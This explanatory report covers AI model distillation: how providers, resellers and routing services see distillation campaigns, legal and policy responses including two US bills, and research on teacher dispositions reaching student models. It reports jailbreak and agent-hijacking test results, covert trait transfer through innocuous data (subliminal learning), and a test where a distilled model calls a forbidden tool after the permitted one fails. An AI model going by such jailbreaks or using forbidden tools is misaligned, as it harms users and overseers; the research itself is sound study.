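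Researchers can read the reasoning of open-weight models, but what they learn may not apply to the strongest closed ones. Providers could give vetted researchers the raw traces under an agreement not to train on them. This would reveal little to distillers, since a few hundred researchers need far fewer traces than a training campaign collects, and the provider would know who had them. Ordinary customers would still not see the reasoning. As substitutes for the hidden traces improve, hiding them slows distillers less but deprives customers of the same information, so the case for hiding them from customers weakens.

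## Access controls and law

A provider can also try to keep distillers from getting answers at all. This is difficult because the company that built a model often isn't the one selling access to it, and a buyer in China may get access through a chain of several businesses.

### Who stands between the teacher and the buyer

CNAS sorts the signs of a distillation campaign into four kinds: what the customer asks for in prompts, who holds the account, where the requests come from on the network, and how the customer behaves over time. Each business that handles a request sees a different part of this evidence.

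| Business | What it does | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | Sells access through its own API | All four kinds of sign, but only on its own API |
| Cloud provider, such as Amazon | Runs other companies' models for its own customers | All four kinds for the models it runs, while the developer may see little |
| Routing service, such as OpenRouter | Offers one connection to many providers' models | Its customer's account, which it may not pass on to the company running the model |
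| Transfer station | Resells access to people whom the provider does not serve | Prompts and customers in some cases, very little in others |

Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service send their requests to Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon promises not to share prompts or answers with the models' developers, and privacy is part of what its customers pay for. Anthropic therefore can't search those requests for the patterns it looks for on its own service.

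Routing services have ordinary uses, such as choosing the cheapest model for each task or switching when one provider's servers fail. But when a Chinese laboratory sends a request through one, the company running the model can't distinguish it from the service's other requests. The routing service has the information that would identify the customer, but it is not obliged to share it.

Suppose a distiller collects 900,000 answers from GPT-5.5, a third each through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company has to recognise the campaign from its own 300,000 requests. Any requests sent through transfer stations arrive mixed with those of unrelated customers. The prompts are the only information certain to reach the company running the model, because the model can't answer without them. Anthropic's published totals therefore cover only what one company could see, and nobody has a total for a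 whole campaign across providers.

These businesses also have different reasons to look for distillation. Developers lose the most from it and earn little from it. Cloud providers profit from offering many models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and routing services profit from higher traffic. CNAS found a transfer station that lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses, so bans probably raise its prices more than they threaten its business.

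### Checking customers

Developers and cloud providers screen new customers, monitor how accounts behave and run automatic checks on prompts. The main drawback is the burden on honest customers. Toner told the Senate that many ways of restricting distillation would also flag legitimate activity and so hinder normal commercial use. For example, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, but a start-up whose app suddenly becomes popular might do the same.

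Stricter identity checks slow sign-ups and require customers to provide more personal or company information. They can also be hard to introduce quickly, which is why Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026.

A provider that bans access from a country gives up its sales there. The ban also creates demand for transfer stations, which resell access. Their customers include many Chinese programmers and researchers who only want help with coding or translation. CNAS counted more than 50,000 transactions at the top reseller of Claude access. Purchases by these programmers and researchers keep the resellers in business, and distillers use the same resellers. A provider that sold openly in China would earn this money and know more about its customers, but it would need another way to keep out rival laboratories.

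Providers can also limit what customers do with a model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic introduced in October to stop users from changing the history of a conversation. The safeguard makes hidden reasoning harder to extract, but it could inconvenience developers who edit the history for harmless reasons, such as shortening it.

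### Sharing intelligence between companies

Each company sees only part of a campaign, so the three agencies recommend that developers, cloud providers and routing services compare what they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has begun to do this. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

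Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a shared list of customers to refuse could look like a boycott. In 2014, American regulators said that properly designed sharing of technical warnings about cyberattacks should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote an exemption for such sharing into law the following year. Distillation fits that exemption badly because it abuses a commercial service and needs no malware or break-in. Just Security expects that narrow sharing would survive a legal challenge, but says that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until regulators issue new guidance.

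Privacy law is a separate obstacle to sharing information across the industry. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether this covers industry-wide sharing.

CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes calculated from a prompt. Two companies with matching or similar hashes can tell that they received related prompts without showing each other the text. This would protect privacy better than exchanging conversations, but if one company wrongly flagged a customer, that customer could lose access to all of them.

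In June, CNAS noted that Elon Musk's company xAI did not belong to the forum, and recommended inviting routing services to join for this purpose.

### Releasing a model to fewer customers

A developer can offer its strongest model only to selected customers or keep it inside the company. A few known customers are much easier to monitor, and distillers can't query a model that is only available internally. But the developer loses sales, and independent researchers lose the chance to test the model. Toner warns that companies must not use intellectual property protection as an excuse to withhold information about risks from the government and the public.

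Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, says that five months later an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's.

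This doesn't show that anyone distilled Mythos Preview. Zhipu may have developed the ability through its own training or by training on the outputs of models sold to the public, and the three agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Restricting one model may therefore limit access to a dangerous ability only until other companies sell models that have it.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

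Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the campaigns they found breached their terms. A provider can close the account and sue for damages, but it may be hard to identify the customer behind a reseller and harder to collect money from a company in China. A contract also generally binds only those who agree to it. Someone who downloads the finished student model has not accepted the provider's terms, and someone who buys access from a transfer station may not have either.

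Copyright gives the provider little protection against distillation. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. An answer that a model writes without much human contribution therefore probably has no copyright. Even if it did, OpenAI's business terms give the customer ownership of the output. Copyright also protects wording, not methods, and a distiller mostly wants the student model to learn the methods.

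Pressing a copyright claim could also be awkward for the providers. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. A company that defends this practice would find it hard to argue that nobody may train on its model's text.

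Trade secret law is more promising. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets "by improper means". Under federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering.

A provider claiming trade secret theft would point to the false names on the accounts, and the accused company would reply that it had studied answers sold to millions of people. The provider's claim seems strongest for hidden reasoning, which it never meant to show anyone. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends considering sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law targets trade secret theft, so using it would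 depend on winning this argument.

CNAS also thinks that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. These laws concern how the distiller got access, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anyone owned the answers. Reaching the people responsible is harder. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. Customers had used the models to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

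### Why chip controls do not cover a model's answers

Export controls on chips restrict who can receive or use certain hardware. When someone in China queries a model running in Virginia, the chips stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. American export rules also cover some software and technology, but CNAS reported in June that the Commerce Department did not count cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items.

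The department's newest rule requires licences for access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times. This can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a student model, but this rule, too, does not restrict buying a teacher model's answers.

The Commerce Department's Entity List also might not stop a provider from answering a listed company's questions. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the three agencies accuse it of distilling American models after that date. The providers' terms also prohibited such distillation, so the case mainly shows that listing a company does little if nobody can identify it as the customer.

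The June restrictions on Fable 5 showed that the government can limit access to a particular model. But they applied to every foreign national, whether or not they were distilling anything. CNAS proposes two more targeted measures. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access through cloud services and APIs. Alternatively, the president could declare a national emergency and forbid American companies from providing AI services to named foreign companies. CNAS would start with financial sanctions on the resellers and a ban on services to the Chinese developers, and freeze the developers' assets only if they continued distilling.

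### What the US government has done

Kratsios signed the White House memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, the White House promises to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum itself imposes no penalty. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares these promises to the measures that failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

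The first of the two main bills in Congress was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, then led the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5252. The table describes both bills as introduced, but the House committee has since amended the House bill.

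| | H.R. 8283 | S. 5252 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Department leading the investigation | State | Commerce |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add each company | Commerce must add each company |
| Freezing assets | The president may do it | The president must do it, unless he grants a waiver |
| Progress | The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 | The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee |

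Whether the president "may" or "must" impose sanctions affects bargaining. Just Security prefers discretion because the president can then offer to hold back sanctions if a laboratory stops its campaign and makes commitments that others can verify. The U.S. Senate bill keeps some discretion through the waiver, but the president would have to certify to Congress that each waiver was in the national interest. A Chinese company might therefore doubt that stopping would spare it, though it would also find the threat of sanctions more credible.

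Neither bill appears close to becoming law on its own. Just Security said Congress might add H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members proposed in October, is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology first distinguish distillation attacks from the normal sharing of open models, then write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks.

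As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou. On 20 November, the two House committees were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, which could include limiting American access to Chinese models. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, though they describe this as part of a commercial strategy, not a response to sanctions. Such a restriction would affect future models more than the weights American companies have already downloaded.

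### Objections to the proposed rules

Lambert objects that broad rules against distillation would hurt American researchers and people who build open models. The two bills are aimed at foreign persons, so they would not sanction these groups directly. The Senate bill counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so it would not sanction a Chinese doctoral student at an American university either.

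The indirect effects could still be large. Under both bills as introduced, any breach of a provider's ban on training with its outputs counts as a "model extraction attack", however small. A university laboratory in Paris that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could be considered an attacker, and American researchers might then hesitate to work with it.

Sanctions could also cut Americans off from useful teacher models. The best teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments was QwQ-32B, made by Alibaba, one of the companies the agencies accuse. Just Security expects that freezing developers' assets would raise difficult questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models. The House committees found that such use was already widespread and hard to track.

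Both bills call authorised distillation a legitimate research method and exempt anything the provider permits, which supporters can cite in their defence. But because providers write the terms and can change them, private companies would decide much of what the law punishes. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 as a starting point but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

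*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, describes a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also reports calls for explicit protection of open-source work and safety research. These changes seem a good trade-off, since the campaigns Anthropic described in February used fraudulent accounts and would still fall under the law.

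The same article reports concern about the evidence needed to put a company on the public list. It also describes a proposal to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both bills let officials infer a customer's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of its requests. Some inference is unavoidable because outsiders can't see the training run. But the September advisory named teacher models that did not exist during the campaign it described, so a company facing sanctions should be able to see and challenge the dates.

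Toner has a different objection, which is that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention away from other theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Uren similarly complains that the White House memorandum doesn't mention chip controls, which he considers the government's most effective tool.

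FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, replies that distillation is a way around chip controls, because a company can copy an American model's abilities instead of training its own from scratch. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China could follow six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost. That 10- to 20-fold saving is larger than Epoch AI thinks likely. A distiller also still needs a lot of computing power for its own training.

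Toner favours measures against distillation, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, that also help against other threats. CNAS and the three agencies recommend similar measures. Clearer antitrust and privacy guidance would let companies start on them without waiting for Congress to agree on sanctions.

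## Which dispositions pass through the visible content of outputs

Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss on every token of an answer, so a developer who trains a model on a rival's coding answers to gain the coding skill also trains it on everything else in the text. If the teacher opens by praising the question, warns about side effects or gets a date wrong, the student becomes more likely to do the same. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 copied its habit of answering in lists far better than they copied its knowledge.

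A student learns these habits mainly for the kinds of prompts in its training data. Flattery can turn up in almost any conversation, so almost any dataset from a flattering teacher will contain examples of it. A refusal to help make a nerve agent appears only if somebody asks for that help, so a million programming answers may contain no such refusals, even though they may include thousands of examples of the teacher's politeness.

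The distiller's instructions also affect what the student learns. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe alternatives. A student trained on these would learn to avoid subjects that Claude avoided only because the prompt told it to.

### Teachers trained to accept or avoid harm

Commercial teachers differ in many ways, which makes it hard to trace one disposition from teacher to student. To address this, Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, started from one model and made teachers that differed mainly in how they weighed harm to people against getting a job done.

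Tang and Yen trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using 22 unfinished first-person sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence concerns a change that has a 2% chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead. During training, Tang and Yen also pushed each model's activations towards the opposite ending, so the model had to learn its own ending strongly enough to produce it anyway. They made a second pair of teachers from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in the same way.

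They measured the disposition with ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and has it choose between two options. In one scenario, new delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. Other scenarios put only property at risk, which helps to identify models that have become overcautious in general.

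Harm avoidance was 51% in the original Qwen3-32B. It fell to 25% in the harm-accepting version but rose only to 56% in the harm-avoiding version. Neither version changed significantly in general knowledge, instruction-following or willingness to comply with plainly harmful requests. A control teacher trained on neutral choices, such as metres or feet, had about the same harm avoidance as the original.

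The teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version of Qwen3-32B had answered correctly at least once, and fine-tuned students on one correct answer to each. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The table shows each student's harm avoidance, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on each teacher's answers.

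| Teacher | Student | Before | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 46 | 31 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 25 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 45 | 28 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 27 | 31 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14 | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

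Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teacher chose the safe option 15 to 28 points more often than students of the harm-accepting one. Tang and Yen retrained two of the students twice more with different random seeds and got gaps of 17 to 23 points, so random variation in training doesn't explain the result. The Mistral teachers had less effect. Granite showed a gap of less than half a point, and Tang and Yen did not establish why. The size of the effect doesn't seem to depend on whether teacher and student share a developer, because the Mistral teachers moved Ministral less than they moved Qwen2.5-7B.

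The harm-accepting results are less alarming when compared with the students' scores in the "before" column. Training on the original Qwen3-32B's answers raised harm avoidance in all three students. Training on the harm-accepting version's answers mostly prevented that increase, and two of the three students still ended slightly above where they had started. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by four points, which was not statistically significant.

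The harm-avoiding students also became more cautious when nobody was in danger. Granite accepted property damage for the sake of the job in 95% of the property-only scenarios before training on the harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B's answers, and in 82% afterward. So the students partly learned general caution. But whether a student's teacher accepted or avoided harm had no consistent effect on how often the student complied with harmful requests.

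Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation with Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, using the Qwen3-32B teachers as scorers. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance averaged 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's averages were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from fine-tuning, but they appeared even though neither student trained on any text its teacher wrote. Granite acquired the disposition without gaining the skill, since its accuracy on new science questions fell in every run.

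### Whether the training data showed the disposition

The answers were correct solutions to science and reasoning questions and contained no harmful requests, refusals or open discussion of safety, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to suspect either teacher.

The two Qwen3-32B teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions, mostly at common words and punctuation. The words with the largest differences included "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. These words, or close variants, also appear in the endings used to train the teachers, such as one about rounding a risk down and another about judging a practice on its effects alone. Some of that vocabulary may have carried over into the teachers' science answers. If so, a teacher that acquired its disposition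 differently might leave different or weaker traces.

When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from the loss, the gap between the two teachers' students shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Excluding the same number of other positions did not noticeably reduce the gap. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased every answer before training. The result is therefore closer to subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that shows no sign of it, than to the copying of visible habits.

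### What R1's students took on

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the R1 students, whose teacher had not been altered for the study, with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. The table shows averages, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | Instruction-tuned models | R1 students |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
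| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic content | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Private details leaked, direct request | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Private details leaked, after three examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private details leaked, after three examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |

On average, the students were about as toxic as the instruction-tuned models, more prone to stereotypes and better at protecting private details. Some students differed widely from their counterparts, however. Under neutral instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter student and the Llama student scored higher for toxicity than their counterparts (23 against 12 and 20 against 8), while the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter students scored lower (16 against 33 and 22 against 27). The students' scores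 ranged only from 16 to 23, compared with 8 to 33 for the instruction-tuned models. This narrower range would be expected if the same R1 text had pulled models with different starting points towards a common level.

The increase in stereotyping under neutral instructions, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the smallest student, which gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its counterpart. The other three students stayed at 2% or below. The cause is more likely a weakness of very small models than a strong prejudice passed on by R1, because the larger students should have picked that up too.

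These results are consistent with students inheriting some of R1's traits and not others, but they don't prove it, because Kini and colleagues didn't test R1 itself. The Qwen students also began as pre-trained models, without the instruction-tuned models' extra training, so where a student did worse, it may never have learned the better behaviour.

The choice of data seems to matter as much as the choice of teacher. Kini and colleagues also tested the s1.1 models, successors to s1 that were trained on only 1,000 reasoning problems with traces written by R1. Their average toxicity under neutral instructions was 41.9, about twice that of the R1 students. DeepSeek had trained its own students on about 200,000 general examples alongside the reasoning problems, which may have helped them keep behaving normally in ordinary conversation.

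### Whether the teacher's safeguards survive

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain its safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. The White House memorandum of April went further, saying that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

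The student never had the teacher's safeguards, so distillation mostly doesn't "strip" them. Some safeguards are outside the teacher model. Providers run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they close the accounts of people who misuse the service. A student can't learn these measures from the teacher's text.

A student model could learn the teacher's written refusals, but distillers have little reason to collect them. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described targeted skills such as coding and reasoning. A developer that keeps only correct answers will also discard refusals, since a refusal doesn't solve the problem.

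Suppose a distiller sends 100,000 programming requests, 1,000 of which concern computer security, and the teacher refuses 200 of those. After the distiller filters out refusals, the dataset contains up to 800 examples of the teacher helping with security work and none that show which requests it refuses. The tens of thousands of other answers still reflect its tone, its habits of checking work and its judgement about which risks to mention. The student can therefore learn much of the teacher's character without learning its refusals.

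A student trained on data without refusals can become either more or less safe. The original Qwen3-32B complied with 29% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Training on its science answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate from 34% to 49%, but lowered Ministral's from 68% to 58% and Granite's from 33% to 25%. Kini and colleagues report a much worse result on another set of harmful prompts, with safety scores of about 80% for instruction-tuned models and 20% for distilled ones.

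Anthropic is right that its safeguards won't transfer automatically. But a distiller that wanted a safer model could deliberately collect refusals, or train in its own safeguards, for a small fraction of the cost of a large distillation campaign. So whether the finished model has safeguards depends largely on its developer.

### How followers' models behave

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

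If DeepSeek did train on American models' outputs, it did not pick up those models' resistance to jailbreaks. But the tests can't show that distillation caused the weakness, because a company that had never used an American model but had done little safety training could get the same results. CAISI also had an interest in the comparison, since its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That interest is unlikely to explain a gap of 94% to 8%.

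Kimi K3 is a more direct case, because the US government says that Moonshot trained it on Claude Fable 5's outputs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the assessment doesn't compare K3's refusals with theirs.

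Followers also differ from each other. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but CAISI found signs that it resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Zhipu is also among the developers accused of distilling American models, so the resistance could have come from those models or from Zhipu's own training. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

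Followers differ most clearly from their alleged teachers on politics. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, a level similar to DeepSeek's.

CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition groups and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. CEIAS attributes this to China's rules on AI content. A student model trained only on Claude's outputs would be unlikely to answer a question about another country with Beijing's positions, so the developers' own training probably explains most of this behavior.

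Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes research on two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Both favoured Beijing more when answering in Chinese than in English. Neither developer has to follow Chinese content rules, so the tilt more likely comes from the Chinese text in the models' training data. An American teacher model could pass some of this tilt to a student through its answers in Chinese.

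### What later training can overwrite

RLVR rewards correct answers, so it doesn't directly push a model to change dispositions that make no difference to correctness. DeepScaleR, for example, is the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student after further reinforcement learning on maths. Under neutral instructions, Kini and colleagues measured its toxicity at 23.6, compared with 23.3 for the R1 student, and its rate of stereotyped answers at 43%, compared with 39%. They attribute DeepScaleR's toxicity to reinforcement learning because they compare it with an ordinary Qwen model, but the R1 student was already about as toxic. In this one small model, reinforcement learning changed little of what distillation had produced, though longer training on more varied tasks might change more.

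Training aimed at the disposition itself has a larger effect. Tang and Yen applied DPO to some of their students, using 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This raised harm avoidance from 28% to 66% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B, and from 45% to 73% in the original teacher's student. The gap between them shrank from 17 points to seven. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap barely changed, from 15 points to 13.

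DPO also had more effect when the harm was obvious. In a separate test, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student could choose a forbidden tool after the permitted one kept failing. When the forbidden tool's name revealed the harm, DPO cut forbidden calls from 75% to 26% of the scenarios in which the student used any tool. When the name sounded harmless, DPO cut them only from 86% to 70%, although the tool's description still stated the consequences. The 26% may be too low, because more than half of that student's scenarios ended early and the test counts those as safe.

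Mixing teachers dilutes the influence of each one. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance no longer differed significantly from that of a student trained on the original teacher alone. For Granite, they had to replace three quarters of the answers to get the same result. Commercial developers usually combine several teachers with data of their own, so a single teacher's influence on a finished product is probably weaker than in these experiments.

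Dispositions that a developer deliberately trains into a model can be hard to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove embedded official messaging. But those developers started from the model's weights, so they inherited everything the original developer had trained into it. A student model trained only on such a model's answers to coding questions would be exposed to far less of the messaging.

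## How traits pass through data that shows no sign of them

The science answers in Tang and Yen's experiment were ordinary prose, which can carry faint hints. Alex Cloud and colleagues had already reported a more extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published the following year. Their student model picked up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

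### From lists of numbers to a favourite animal

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, often through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message. The prompt might say that the model loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
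4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers and ask it about its favourite animal. The student is a copy of the same model without the system prompt.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with 10,000 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 9% of its replies to 50 questions of this kind. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving copy of itself, it mentioned them in up to 50% of replies when the researchers trained and tested it with Qwen's standard system prompt, and in up to 98% when they used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also passed to the student, but a preference for dolphins did not.

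Cloud and colleagues also trained students on program code and reasoning traces, with similar results. Shuffling the numbers among the teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the student wasn't just learning to associate certain numbers with owls. The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models.

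A student model can pick up traits related to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that related traits rise together, often by more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for one city might produce a student with a stronger preference for a neighbouring one.

It is also debatable whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments use teachers that like the animal, so a student that names owls more often may only be more likely to mention owls in any context. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report an observation that counts against this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*: a student trained on numbers from a teacher that likes cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal.

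### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step on some objective. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any prompts. To a first approximation, this step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's objective, and it usually makes the student slightly better.

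Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument, which also covers ordinary networks. Let $\mathcal{L}_T$ be the loss that the teacher trained on. Its step changes its parameters by

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$$

Let $J$ be a table of how much each output on the student's training prompts changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

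$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

The effect of that step on the teacher's loss is then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_T\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The last expression is minus a square, so the loss can fall or stay the same but not rise.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's training raised them by 1 and 2. The student is trained on one output, which rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output has risen by 3 − 2 = 1. Training the student to match this increase moves its weights in the proportions +3 and −1. The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the step as a whole still points partly in the teacher's direction, because 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 is positive. If the output instead rose by 2 for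 each unit of the first weight, the teacher's changes would cancel out in the output and the student would learn nothing.

A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$. The two tables then no longer combine into a square, so the result can be positive or negative. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs would also be unrelated to the trait.

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their teacher learned the digits in the normal way. The student started from the same initial parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which didn't represent any digit, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of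 real digits, compared with 10% for random guessing.

At 78% of steps, the student's update also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This small bias, repeated over many steps, produced the whole effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed it, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

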